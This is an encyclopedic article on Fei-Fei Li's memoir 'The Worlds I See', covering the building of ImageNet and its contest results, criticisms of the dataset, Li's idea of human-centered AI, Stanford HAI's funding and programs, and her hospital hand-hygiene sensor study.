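# Fei-Fei Li's The Worlds I See and human-centered AI

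## The memoir, its author and its reviews

*The Worlds I See: Curiosity, Exploration, and Discovery at the Dawn of AI* is a memoir by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. It came out on November 7, 2023 from Moment of Lift Books, an imprint that, according to GeekWire, belongs to Melinda French Gates and Flatiron Books. Li led ImageNet, a dataset of roughly 15 million photographs sorted into about 22,000 categories, which researchers used to train and compare programs that recognize objects in pictures. The book recounts that work and her life, from a childhood in Chengdu, China, to a professorship at Stanford. It also argues for what Li calls human-centered AI, which draws on the study of human intelligence, augments people, and is developed by people who let its effects on society guide their work.

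### Li's career

Li graduated in physics from Princeton in 1999 and earned a doctorate in electrical engineering from Caltech in 2005, according to the biography in Ferriss's podcast transcript, *Dr. Fei-Fei Li, The Godmother of AI*. She directed Stanford's AI Lab from 2013 to 2018 and spent a sabbatical in 2017 and 2018 as chief scientist of AI at Google Cloud. In 2019 she and the philosopher John Etchemendy launched the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI), which they co-directed.

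She later co-founded World Labs, a startup that builds "world models", AI systems that generate three-dimensional scenes and simulate how they change when someone moves or acts in them. The chipmaker AMD, an early backer, announced its investment in March 2026 in *Investing in World Labs* (2026) and agreed to buy the whole company six months later. Lilly's *AMD To Buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs For $8.2B* (2026) reports that the deal was all stock and the second-largest acquisition in AMD's history. Oreskovic's *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* (2026) describes it as a new part of AMD's effort to compete with Nvidia, its rival in the graphics processors that AI runs on. AMD closed the purchase on November 16, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026). Li is now an executive vice president and AMD's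 chief scientist. She reports directly to the chief executive, Lisa Su, according to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026).

Li's new job is a little at odds with how she presents herself in the book. In the first chapter she calls Google her first nonacademic employer since her family's dry-cleaning shop, and worries that people will take her for an industry insider. Three years after publication, she is an insider, at a company that sells hardware to AI developers. She has had a commercial stake in the field since World Labs began, and readers need to consider that when they judge her later statements on policy, though it doesn't count against anything she wrote in 2023.

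### Some terms

The economist Shane Greenstein (2024) points out in *A Review of Fei-Fei Li's book, The Worlds I See* that Li never gives newcomers an overview or timeline of the field. A few terms therefore need explaining before the story makes sense.

Early AI researchers mostly wrote rules by hand. In machine learning, the program instead finds patterns in examples, called training data. Li describes this as "learning what to do rather than being told", a line Shepherd quotes. For a program that names objects, the training data are photographs that people have already given labels such as "dog" or "violin".

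A neural network is one kind of program that learns this way. A computer stores a photograph as numbers, and a color picture 200 pixels on each side takes 120,000 of them. The network passes these numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs *x* by weights *w*, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and applies a fixed function *f*, giving *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*). The last layer gives a score for each possible label. During training, the computer compares these scores with the correct label and shifts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, then repeats this with many more batches of photographs. Deep learning means doing this with many layers and a lot of data.

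Two of the book's worries follow from this design. Nobody writes the weights, so even the engineers who trained a network may be unable to explain a particular answer. The network can also learn only from the data people give it. Li admits that photographs from the internet, including those in her own dataset, ImageNet, give a "predominately white, Western, and often male picture of everyday life". Programs trained on such photographs do worse with everyone else. Raymond Pun quotes her description in his review of *The Worlds I See* for *College & Research Libraries*.

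Bias of that sort is one of AI's present harms, meaning the damage it already does or is starting to do. In an interview for McKinsey's *Author Talks*, Li also named disinformation, job disruption, loss of privacy and weaponization. She added the lack of public investment in AI, which she thinks many people miss. Li thinks the present harms deserve more urgency than existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

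### How the book is built

The book opens on June 26, 2018, with Li walking through Washington to testify before the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. Macmillan has published this chapter, *Pins and Needles in D.C.*, as an excerpt. Li is still on leave at Google, during the public turn against Silicon Valley that journalists were calling the "techlash". Less than a day earlier she was with her mother in a Palo Alto hospital, and she drafted much of her testimony in a chair outside the intensive care unit. The other witnesses are Tim Persons of the Government Accountability Office and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, which Li introduces as a recently founded start-up. As the room fills, she repeats to herself the one idea she has come with, that the motives of the people who develop AI matter and that the motive must explicitly be human benefit. Her written statement, *House Science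 Committee Testimony* (2018), starts from a remark she often makes to students, that there is nothing "artificial" about AI, because people inspire it, create it and feel its impact.

The story then returns to China and continues in chronological order. The remaining eleven chapters are *Something to Chase*, *A Narrowing Gulf*, *Discovering the Mind*, *First Light*, *The North Star*, *A Hypothesis*, *Experimentation*, *What Lies Beyond Everything?*, *Deceptively Simple*, *No One's to Control* and *The Next North Star*. Li calls the result a "double helix memoir", with one strand following the growth of AI as a science and the other her own growth as a scientist. She added the personal strand late. According to the review in The Conversation, a colleague turned down her first draft, which she has called a "very nerdy book".

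The early chapters contain little about AI. Li's father took her out to the rice fields to look for butterflies and stick insects, just to enjoy them. Her drive came from her mother, who had been denied a good education during the Cultural Revolution because of her family background. In 1992, when Li was 15, the family settled in Parsippany, New Jersey. They had arrived with less than $20, according to Stanford HAI's *Fei-Fei Li* (2023), and she worked in restaurants while she learned English. Bob Sabella, a high-school mathematics teacher, became her mentor and lent the family money to buy a dry-cleaning business. When Princeton offered her a full scholarship, she asked two school advisors to check that she had read the letter correctly.

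The two strands meet during a summer job at Berkeley. Li joined a team of neuroscientists who placed hair-thin electrodes in the part of a cat's brain that handles vision. They turned the signals into sound and then back into visual patterns, recovering something close to the picture the cat had been looking at. The experiment left her with a lasting interest in what vision is, which she took to Caltech. There she began to suspect that a program would need an enormous number of labeled pictures to see well. That idea led to ImageNet, and in 2012 a neural network won the project's yearly contest by about ten percentage points. Greenstein singles out Li's account of that result because she doesn't pretend she saw it coming. She had expected the data to matter, but she was as surprised as anyone by the kind of program that succeeded with it.

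After 2012, the memoir turns to how the technology is used. Li's lab races Google to build software that describes a whole picture in words. She wants programs to grasp, as people do, how the things in a scene relate to one another. She also starts a research project in hospitals. At Google, she lives through the dispute over a military contract. Publishers Weekly's review, *The Worlds I See* (2023), points out her awkwardness in weighing her colleagues' good intentions against her fear of "digital authoritarianism". The book ends with Li back at Stanford, teaching neural networks to a class of 600.

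### What the life story argues

Li calls the question that guides a scientist's work a "North Star." The image comes from a hiking trip she took at age ten, when her art teacher showed the children how to find the star from the Big Dipper. Her models are physicists such as Einstein and Schrödinger, who asked what she calls audacious questions. Her own question began as "what is vision?" and widened into "what is intelligence?" It also led her to ask "what is data?", which few of her colleagues were asking. Li claims that this kind of curiosity, pursued for years without reward, produces discoveries that a search for quick results would miss.

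ImageNet is good evidence for that, up to a point. It succeeded only years into Li's career as a professor, and a researcher who wanted a safe run of publications would have dropped it. But the book also shows how much else she needed. She came close to taking a job in consulting or finance, and stayed in science because her mother questioned her hard and was willing to go without. WIRED even says that the ImageNet project "is comprehensible only when we understand her personal journey". Greenstein notes that a loan, a Princeton scholarship, a paid summer post and a Caltech scholarship kept her going, though each was barely enough, and he wonders how many equally talented people dropped out for lack of one. A memoir by someone who succeeded can't show that, or how many scientists followed a star just as faithfully and found nothing.

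The second argument comes from her mother's illness. Li spent much of her adult life in hospital rooms, and around 2015 she and a physician, Arnie Milstein, set out to use computer vision to detect when clinicians forgot to clean their hands, a lapse that she says causes tens of thousands of hospital infections a year. In the chapter, which Science Friday reprinted as *Keeping Humans At The Center Of Artificial Intelligence*, Li is frank that the work looked unattractive to young computer scientists. Four candidates in a row called the project "super interesting" but declined to join. No dataset existed, and medical journals took a year or two to publish a paper, compared with a few months in computer science.

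Milstein then arranged for Li to spend a shift following Terry Platchek, a pediatrician. She was meant to count hand-washing but watched the care instead. One veteran nurse was devastated because a patient had recently fallen, the first in the nurse's decades-long career. Platchek told Li that he was tired of hearing technology executives talk about putting people like him out of work, and that she and Milstein seemed to be the only ones who wanted to help him. Li concluded that the thinking "had to begin with the people themselves", and on her way home she made a rule that no new member of the team would write any code before shadowing a clinician.

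The shadowing rule is a concrete and sensible way to design tools, and it is the book's clearest account of what "human-centered" requires of an engineer. It is harder to apply when the people involved want different things. The system protects patients by watching nurses, and a hospital that can record every missed hand-wash can also discipline staff for it. Greenstein and Pun both note that Li raises the danger to privacy herself. But the shadowing rule doesn't provide a way to weigh the patient's interests against the nurse's, or to stop an employer from using the system for another purpose. Those decisions belong to hospitals and legislators, which may be why Li begins the book in a congressional hearing room.

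### Reviews

Most reviewers liked the book. In September 2023, Publishers Weekly called it "affecting" and valued its inside view of how Silicon Valley handles ethical questions, though the review wrongly gave Li's doctorate as computer science. The Financial Times named it one of the best books of the year and, according to Pan Macmillan, called it "a powerful plea for keeping humanity at the centre" of the technology. In the engineering magazine *IEEE Micro*, Greenstein praised it as easy to devour and hard to digest, and called the pages on the 2012 contest an "uncommonly beautiful piece of science writing".

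The sharpest dissent came early, from Kirkus Reviews' *The Worlds I See* (2023), which found many of the scientific sections "murky and tedious for readers without a tech background" and felt that jargon and a somewhat distant narration weakened Li's call for a human-centered approach. Pun, a librarian, thought by contrast that Li does an excellent job of breaking down complex ideas. The difference depends partly on the reader's background. Greenstein makes nearly the same point as Kirkus, but favorably, saying that the book expects an educated reader who already knows the context and should suit the technically minded.

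The critics point to mostly different omissions. Greenstein wanted more on universities and companies. Li reports that the most advanced models now need more money and talent than most university labs can afford, but she doesn't say which research universities should keep for themselves, or what happens to training when companies hire away the professors and keep their methods secret. He also asked what AI4ALL, the nonprofit she co-founded to bring underrepresented high-school students into AI, had actually achieved. Pun objects that Li, who was born in China and insists that AI depends on global collaboration, says nothing about the rivalry between China and the United States. The omission about companies now looks the most serious, because Li has since moved to a chipmaker herself.

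The endorsements on Macmillan's page for *The Worlds I See* differ from reviews because publishers collect endorsements to sell books. They come from the biochemist Jennifer Doudna, the Pixar co-founder Ed Catmull, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Rice, who heads the Hoover Institution at Stanford, calls the book the best explanation of AI she has read.

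None of the reviewers at Publishers Weekly, Kirkus Reviews, *IEEE Micro*, *College & Research Libraries* or The Conversation tests Li's view of which AI risks matter most. Kirkus complains only that she "misses an opportunity to meaningfully weigh in on a pressing current issue", but doesn't say what she should have said. Greenstein is glad that she avoids simplistic declarations. Pun repeats her warnings about bias and opacity and agrees with them. The Conversation's reviewer comes closest, noting that Li explicitly distances herself from people like Hinton who see an existential crisis in the latest advances. The reviewer approves of her attention to "tangible social risks" but never asks whether Hinton might be right. Hinton, who endorsed the book, praises Li for a clear-eyed account of AI's "awesome potential—and danger", but doesn't specify which danger he means.

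## ImageNet and the case for data

In the mid-2000s, most researchers who wanted computers to recognize objects worked on better algorithms and tested them on a few thousand photographs. Li hypothesized that programs failed on new pictures mainly because they had learned from too few examples with too little variety, and that a far larger training set would help more than a better model. *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017), a talk looking back on ImageNet, describes the aim as shifting the field's focus from modeling to data, "lots of data".

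The failure she had in mind is overfitting. A program with many adjustable weights can get nearly every training photograph right by relying on coincidences, such as all the boats in the collection being on blue water, and then miss a boat on a trailer. Researchers measure overfitting by the generalization gap, the error rate on new photographs minus the error rate on the training ones. They can narrow the gap by using a simpler program, which can't memorize as much, or, as Li chose to do, by adding varied examples until the coincidences no longer hold.

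Li was arguing partly against her own earlier work. As a graduate student she had studied one-shot learning, which tries to teach a program a new category from very few pictures. She had also helped build Caltech 101, a dataset of about 9,000 images in 101 categories. Researchers commonly used only 15 to 30 images per category for training. The psychologist Irving Biederman had estimated in the 1980s that people can tell apart roughly 30,000 kinds of object, about 300 times as many as Caltech 101 covered. People can recognize things after a single glimpse, but according to Schwarz (2025), in *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*, Li reasoned that a child can do so only after seeing many examples, and that a program would need them too.

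She still needed a list of things to collect pictures of. In January 2007 she moved to Princeton, where the linguist Christiane Fellbaum had a neighboring office. Fellbaum had spent 20 years on WordNet, a database of English that the psychologist George Miller started in 1985. WordNet groups words with the same meaning into "synsets" (synonym sets), about 80,000 of them for nouns, and links them in a hierarchy: a husky is a working dog, a working dog is a dog, and so on up to mammal. Li used this structure for ImageNet and adapted the name. Grainger College of Engineering's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017) dates her decision to build a better dataset to 2006, when she was still at the University of Illinois, so she probably got the categories from WordNet but not the idea for the dataset.

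Few colleagues encouraged her. In the memoir, Jitendra Malik, a senior figure in computer vision, tells her "you've taken this idea way too far" and advises her to grow with her field instead of leaping ahead of it. *李飞飞的移民史和 ImageNet 的诞生史* ("Fei-Fei Li's immigration story and the birth of ImageNet"), a Chinese reader's review on the website Douban, quotes the exchange. Kai Li, a Princeton expert in computer systems who is not related to her, backed the idea, and his student Jia Deng became lead author of the first ImageNet paper.

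### How the team built it

The first plan relied on undergraduates. Li and Deng calculated the work involved using 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidate pictures per category, three people to check each picture, and a speed of two pictures a second.

40,000 × 10,000 × 3 ÷ 2 = 600,000,000 seconds

That is about 19 years of nonstop labeling for one person. (The Douban reviewer says the 19 years is for downloading the pictures, but the calculation is about labeling them.) A hundred people working nonstop would need about ten weeks, so the task was possible in principle, and the obstacle was labor and money. The team then considered having a program do part of the sorting, but it could pick out only what existing algorithms already recognized, and Li wanted the hard cases as well.

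Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, solved the labor problem. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part between 2007 and 2010. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes the procedure. The team sent the synonyms in a synset, such as "whippet", to several image search engines. Each engine returned at most a thousand pictures, so the team widened the search with words from parent categories ("whippet dog", "whippet greyhound") and with translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, they had more than 10,000 candidates per category on average. About 10% of search results were accurate, which leaves roughly 1,000 usable pictures per category, enough to meet the team's target of 500 to 1,000.

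Workers then saw a batch of candidate pictures with the synset's definition and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the ones that contained the object. The team wanted variety, so it encouraged them to accept objects that were partly hidden or surrounded by clutter. The definitions also clarified ambiguous words, so a worker looking for river banks knew not to mark pictures of financial banks.

Workers make mistakes, so several of them judged each picture and a convincing majority decided. Suppose each worker is right 80% of the time and they err independently. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

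0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

So three workers get 89.6% of pictures right, and five get 94.2%. If the category is hard and each worker is right only 60% of the time, three workers get 64.8% right and five get 68.3%. Any fixed number of votes would waste money on easy categories like cats or let errors through on hard ones like rare breeds.

The team therefore set the number of votes separately for each category. At least ten workers judged each picture in a sample from the category, and the team used the results to estimate how likely a given pattern of votes was to be correct. Two yeses and no noes meant a 97% chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat, and a third yes raised that to 90%. Workers then voted on each remaining picture until confidence in its label reached a preset level.

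An independent group checked samples from the mammal and vehicle branches and found 99.7% of the pictures correct on average. Voting can't remove a mistake that most workers share, though. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, with Li as last author, trace most of the remaining errors to fine distinctions, such as those between bird species. They accepted these errors so they could use non-experts and keep to a reasonable budget.

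The first version of ImageNet, in 2009, had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. The team hoped to reach about 50 million images within two years. By August 2014, ImageNet had 14.2 million in 21,841 categories, which made it larger than any other hand-checked collection of its kind.

### The contest

Researchers mostly ignored the dataset at first. The conference that accepted the 2009 paper gave it a poster instead of a talk. In 2010 Li's team started the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest modeled on PASCAL VOC, an existing competition with only 20 categories. Contestants trained their programs on about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, then ran them on at least 100,000 new photographs without seeing the labels.

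Each test photograph had one label, even if it showed several things. If a picture contained a strawberry and an apple and its label was "strawberry", a program that answered "apple" would lose the point for a reasonable answer. The organizers therefore allowed five answers and accepted the result if any of them matched. Top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none did:

error = (1/*N*) Σᵢ minⱼ *d*ᵢⱼ

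Here *N* is the number of test photographs, and *d*ᵢⱼ is 0 if answer *j* for photograph *i* matches the label and 1 if it doesn't. The organizers also tried counting only the first answer, and penalizing an entry less for confusing two kinds of dog than for confusing a dog with a ship. The entries ranked in the same order each time.

The scores below for the years through 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues and cover entries that used only the contest's own training data. The 2016 score comes from Li and Deng, and the scores for 2015 and 2017, the contest's last year, come from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

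| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet (University of Toronto) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | about 3% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

AlexNet's well-known error rate is 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo. The 15.3% came from an entry that also trained on ImageNet pictures from outside the contest set. That is why Quartz's *The inside story of how AI got good enough* gives a winning margin of 10.8 points, but the margin on equal data was just under ten.

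Many people also remember 2015 as the year programs overtook humans, since *Introduction to Computer Vision* puts a trained person's error at about 5%. Russakovsky and colleagues tested only two people to get that figure. One practiced on 500 images, labeled 1,500 more at roughly one a minute, and got 5.1% wrong. The other practiced on 100 and got 12.0% wrong. Over a third of the first person's errors were confusions between similar breeds or species, and about a quarter came from not knowing that the right category was on the list. GoogLeNet had more trouble than people did with small or thin objects and with photo filters. The later programs beat a trained person on a test that includes 120 breeds of dog, but that does not amount to seeing as well as a person does.

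### What the 2012 result proved

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet as a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture. It had 60 million weights, and to discourage it from memorizing the training images, they used dropout, which switches off random units during training. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* credits the success to three unorthodox bets: neural networks, ImageNet, and CUDA, the Nvidia platform that let researchers use graphics chips for other work.

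The data, the algorithm and the chips can't each be given a percentage of the credit, because each was of little use without the others, but the contest does allow some rough comparisons. Every team in 2012 had the same 1.2 million or so training pictures. The runner-up used hand-designed features with a simpler program to choose the label, and did no better than the 2011 winner. Even with all that data, the older methods were wrong on about one picture in four. AlexNet's ten-point drop in error came from a different algorithm and from the chips that made it practical to train. The chips mostly saved time. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards, and ordinary processors would have needed far longer for the same calculations.

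The extra ImageNet pictures cut AlexNet's error rate from 16.4% to 15.3%. Data could still have mattered a lot, since the first million pictures may help much more than the next few million. Neural networks had worked since the 1980s on narrow tasks such as reading the numbers on checks. A network with 60 million weights would very probably have overfitted a dataset the size of Caltech 101. "Without the data, you can't get the results," Olga Russakovsky, who helped run the contest, told Schwarz.

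In object detection, a program must also locate each object. The winning score rose from 22.6% to 43.9% between 2013 and 2014 (here higher is better), and Russakovsky and colleagues tried to separate the causes. They ran the same programs with and without the added training images and found that each addition raised scores by one to four points. One team's improved method gained 5.8 points in a year on the same data. Russakovsky and colleagues concluded that more data was not the only cause of the rise.

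In the 2009 ImageNet paper, Deng and colleagues found that a program that matched new pictures against ImageNet did better with the full dataset than with 100 pictures per category. But even with 100 pictures per category, it beat a cruder program that used the full dataset.

The 2012 result is therefore strong evidence that good recognition needed far more data than researchers had been using, but not that data was enough or mattered more than the algorithm. The most ambitious part of the plan, illustrating most of the nouns in WordNet, also contributed less than its size suggests. AlexNet reached its 16.4% error rate using 1,000 categories and under a tenth of the images. Li and Deng list the limited use of WordNet's hierarchy among the project's unexpected outcomes, and noted in 2017 that most researchers still trained on only a million of the 15 million images. They also cite Chen Sun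 and colleagues, who found that accuracy kept rising with more training images, but that each tenfold increase added about the same amount.

### The memoir and other accounts

According to WIRED, the memoir shows Li determined to defy colleagues who doubted that anyone could label millions of images. Her co-workers largely confirm this account. Deng told Schwarz that using data to build artificial intelligence was "a very bold hypothesis" at the time. Russakovsky recalled that prestige came from building models, and that most people wondered why collecting a dataset would be intellectually interesting.

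The 2009 paper makes a more cautious case for data than either account. Deng and colleagues start from the huge number of pictures on the internet and the problem of organizing and searching them, which Deng remembers as the usual reason for studying data in those years. They list training as one of several uses, along with benchmarking and research on human vision. They write that the next generation of algorithms will need larger datasets, but not that data matters more than algorithms. Perhaps they chose a framing that reviewers would accept, or perhaps the hypothesis became sharper in memory after it succeeded. The accounts agree that the return of neural networks was a surprise, as Li and Deng also list it under "unexpected outcomes."

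A memoir also tends to make a group project look like one person's. In ImageNet (2010), the slides for a talk, Fei-Fei Li names Kai Li as joint lead of the project and calls the researcher Alex Berg the "ImageNet Challenge boss". In the book she calls ImageNet the "largest hand-curated data set in AI's history". Most of the people who curated it were Mechanical Turk workers, whom she and Deng thank in their 2017 list of contributors.

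### Criticisms

WordNet, like any dictionary, contains insults. The team handled nouns for people the same way as nouns for dogs, searching the web for pictures of a "slattern", for example, and asking workers which ones fit. The scholar Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen publicized the results in 2019. Their *Excavating AI* describes a smiling woman in a bikini labeled "slattern" and a young man drinking beer labeled "alcoholic".

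Li replied with an audit, *Towards Fairer Datasets*, written with Kaiyu Yang, Deng, Russakovsky and another colleague. They judged 1,593 of the 2,832 categories for people to be offensive or otherwise unsafe, and found that a picture can reliably show only 158 of the rest. A photograph can show that someone is a scuba diver but not that they are in debt. The team announced that it would remove about half of the 1.5 million pictures of people, according to Crawford and Paglen's statement in The Art Newspaper (2019). The two critics applauded this as a first step but doubted that "technical de-biasing" could solve the deeper problem of classifying people at all.

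Paglen also told WIRED (2019) that the people who build such datasets seem to have "no idea what's in them". The team answered that the audit was part of ongoing work on fairness. Paglen's complaint seems fair, because by Li and Deng's own account the team planned early on to use an "imageability analysis" when choosing categories. The team knew from the start that pictures can't illustrate every noun, but took ten years to apply this strictly to people. The practical damage was smaller than the examples suggest. WIRED points out that most researchers and companies used programs trained on the contest's 1,000 categories, which included only three for people (scuba diver, groom and baseball player).

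Nobody asked the people in ImageNet's photographs for permission. In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) examined past and present versions of the dataset and listed lack of consent among its problems, along with duplicates, erroneous images and dehumanizing content. In 2021 Li and several colleagues blurred the faces in the contest images and found that accuracy fell by no more than one percentage point. Blurring protects people's identities, but they still haven't consented to the use of their photographs.

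The labeling also raises a question about wages. Li and Deng call the crowd of workers "a godsend", but that praise doesn't address their pay. Deng and colleagues describe Mechanical Turk's quality control in detail but don't report what the workers earned. In 2018, Kotaro Hara and colleagues analyzed 3.8 million tasks on the marketplace and estimated that the median worker made about $2 an hour. Their data are from later years and other projects, so ImageNet's own rates may have been higher or lower.

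Benjamin Recht and colleagues made the criticism most relevant to Li's hypothesis in 2019. They collected a new set of test photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing programs on it. Accuracy on the first answer fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The better programs mostly stayed ahead of the worse ones, so the contest's progress was real, and Recht and colleagues didn't think researchers had simply tuned their programs to the old test. They attributed the drop to slightly harder pictures. Training on more than a million varied images had narrowed the generalization gap that Li set out to close, but a small change in how people chose the test photographs widened it again.

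## What Li means by human-centered AI

Li defined human-centered AI in a March 2018 New York Times op-ed, while she was still at Google Cloud. Google reprinted it on its blog as *How to make AI that's good for people*. She gave the approach three goals.

Li's first goal is for AI to "reflect more of the depth that characterizes our own intelligence". A program from her lab had described a photograph as "a man riding a horse" and missed that both were bronze sculptures. Li thought fixing such blind spots would take help from cognitive science, psychology and sociology. The second goal is "enhancing us, not replacing us". During surgery, software could keep track of mundane tasks and guard against fatigue while the surgeon does the work that requires dexterity. The third is for concern about AI's effects on people to guide its development at each step. The concerns she listed were job losses,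 bias, privacy and the race between countries.

The goal of humanlike depth is the most dated. Today's models would rarely miss the bronze, and they improved mainly because developers trained bigger networks on more data, with little help from psychologists. Li has been most demanding about studying AI's effects. In *AI and the future of work, policy and geopolitics*, a New America interview from after Stanford HAI's launch, she says the field should put "just as much effort and resources" into understanding the human impact as into improving the technology.

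Li later described the approach as three rings of responsibility in *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values*, a 2024 interview in Issues in Science and Technology: the individual, the community and society. AI can take away a person's job, worsen bias against a community and spread disinformation through a country, and Li wants developers to think about all of these harms.

### Shneiderman's version, and alignment

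Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, uses the same term for a way of designing products. Engineers used to place machines on a single scale from full human control to full automation, so more of one meant less of the other. In his book *Human-Centered AI* (2022), Shneiderman treats human control and automation as separate scales and argues that a good design can score high on both. A digital camera sets the focus and exposure by itself, but the photographer chooses the picture, sees a preview and can override the settings. Imitating human intelligence is one of Li's goals, but Shneiderman is wary of it and would rather have designers build powerful tools that people can direct.

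Shneiderman's version is easier to check, since a tester can see whether a user can understand, stop or reverse what a product does. Li's version covers more, including harm to people who don't use the product. For example, a camera could pass all of Shneiderman's tests and still be part of a surveillance system that harms the people in the pictures.

AI alignment is another separate problem, that of making a system pursue what its designers or users intend. A hospital system that reports every missed hand-wash, exactly as managers intended, is well aligned, but Li would still ask how it affects the nurses. Her approach also depends on alignment, because a system that pursues the wrong goal can't reliably augment anyone, and developers' good intentions don't solve that technical problem.

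### Stanford HAI

Li and Etchemendy write in Stanford HAI's *Opening the Gate* (2019) that the institute began with a conversation in Li's driveway in the summer of 2016. Li told Etchemendy, then Stanford's provost, that nearly everyone building AI seemed to come from mathematics, computer science and engineering, and that the field needed philosophers, historians and behavioral scientists. Groundwork started in early 2017, and the institute opened on March 18, 2019, with about 50 research projects already under way. Campus Technology (2019) reported 200 participating faculty. The institute's principles are Li's three goals, reordered as human impact, augmentation and intelligence so that the initials spell HAI.

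In May 2026 Stanford merged the institute with its data science program, under the HAI name. The computer scientist James Landay now directs it, while Li co-chairs the advisory council and advises Stanford's president on AI. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (2026) reports that the institute has more than 400 scholars and $60 million in grants to date. Seven years after the institute's launch, the article describes Landay as "now working to define" what human-centered AI means in practice.

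Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) reports income of $36.2 million for the 2024–25 academic year. The institute spent $12.6 million on research. LinkedIn's Reid Hoffman and his wife, Michelle Yee, fund the program that awards its largest grants, and seven teams shared $3.5 million in the 2026 round, according to Stanford HAI's *Hoffman-Yee Research Grants*. The institute's AI Index team now puts AI investment at over $1 trillion, and HAI's income is less than 0.004% of that. Other people also study AI's effects, but Li's call for equal resources is still far from being met.

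The AI Index is HAI's best-known product, a yearly collection of data on AI research, costs, investment and public opinion. Readers had downloaded the 2025 edition more than 114,000 times by September 2025. HAI also teaches policymakers. In 2025 it brought 25 congressional staffers to Stanford for its fifth annual boot camp and 44 California government staffers for a one-day version. That year, 1,234 officials from 80 countries took its free online course.

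The institute's most concrete use of Li's third goal is the Ethics and Society Review, which became part of its grant programs in 2021–22, according to Stanford HAI's *HAI Annual Reports*. Applicants must describe how their project could harm society and how they will reduce that harm, and they don't receive funding until a faculty panel is satisfied. Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who designed the process, found that 58% of the researchers they surveyed after its first year thought it had influenced their project's design. The review applies only to people seeking HAI funding, though, and most AI development happens at companies that don't need it.

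### Public computing power

Li's longest policy campaign is for the National AI Research Resource, a federal program that would give academic and nonprofit researchers computing power, data and training. She served on the task force that planned it. In January 2023, the task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years, and the National Science Foundation started a pilot a year later.

She gave Issues in Science and Technology three reasons for it: public research adds to knowledge, universities train the next generation, and the public needs someone it can trust to evaluate AI. Most people don't know how ibuprofen works, she said, but they take it because public and private researchers have tested it. HAI already does some of this for AI. In 2024–25, its Center for Research on Foundation Models ran 78 language models through five sets of safety tests. But Li called the institute "so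 resource-limited" in this work.

Her best reason is the need for trusted evaluation, because companies can pay for discoveries and train staff but can't credibly grade their own products. Stanford would benefit from the program, but poorer universities would probably gain more because they lack donors like Reid Hoffman. In June 2026 Li told Scientific American that computing power, data and talent were still concentrating rapidly in private companies. She was glad of the innovation this produced but thought the concentration was unsustainable in the long term.

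### Who is in the institute, and who pays

Li and Etchemendy wrote that AI's creators "must be broadly representative of humanity". Within days of the institute's launch, the security entrepreneur Chad Loder pointed out that its website listed 121 faculty members, more than 100 of whom appeared to be white and none Black. After Quartz asked about the list, the institute added a Black philosopher it had left off, but this hardly answered the complaint. Li had been working for years to improve representation in AI, at least for women. She told New America that she had for a long time been the only woman on the faculty of Stanford's AI lab, and that by then five of about 20 were women.

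Stanford HAI takes money from individual donors, philanthropies, companies and government, according to its *Stanford AI Scholars Find Support for Innovation in a Time of Uncertainty* (2025), and Google provides up to $100,000 in computing credits per project. "Gifts and other income" made up 83.5% of the 2024–25 total, but the annual report doesn't show how much of that came from companies. In a 2021 paper comparing technology companies with the tobacco industry, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla found that more than half of the AI faculty whose funding they could trace at four universities, including Stanford, had taken money from large technology companies.

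Vanessa Parli, then HAI's director of research, defends partnerships between universities, government and industry as "essential to driving innovation that benefits society". She was writing after federal cuts, when HAI's grants kept some projects going. She doesn't address the subtler worry that funders influence which questions researchers ask. For instance, HAI's program for corporate members supported a paper on statistical arbitrage, a way for traders to profit from small errors in prices. That work doesn't clearly serve any of Li's three goals.

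### Sensors in the hospital

Li's main example of augmentation from her own research is the hospital project she began with Arnie Milstein. Hospitals usually check hand-washing by paying people to watch, a method she calls "expensive, erroneous, and subjective" in BrainFacts' *Taking a Human Centered Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. Her team instead used depth sensors, which measure the distance to each point in view and produce images of shapes without recognizable faces.

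In 2020, Amit Singh and colleagues, including Li and Milstein, published the results of a test. They used 16 sensors in one hospital unit from March to August 2017 and trained a neural network to tell when someone used a hand-hygiene dispenser. Other people labeled the images to provide the correct answers.

| | Dispenser uses detected | Non-uses correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 92.1% | 98.3% |
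| Human observer | 85.2% | 99.4% |

The network therefore did about as well as a person, and it could watch the whole unit all day. But it would miss about eight of every 100 people who cleaned their hands, and a manager reading its records might mistake those cases for lapses. Singh and colleagues measured only whether the system detected what happened. They didn't test whether it led staff to clean their hands more often or reduced patient infections, the results that would justify the cameras.

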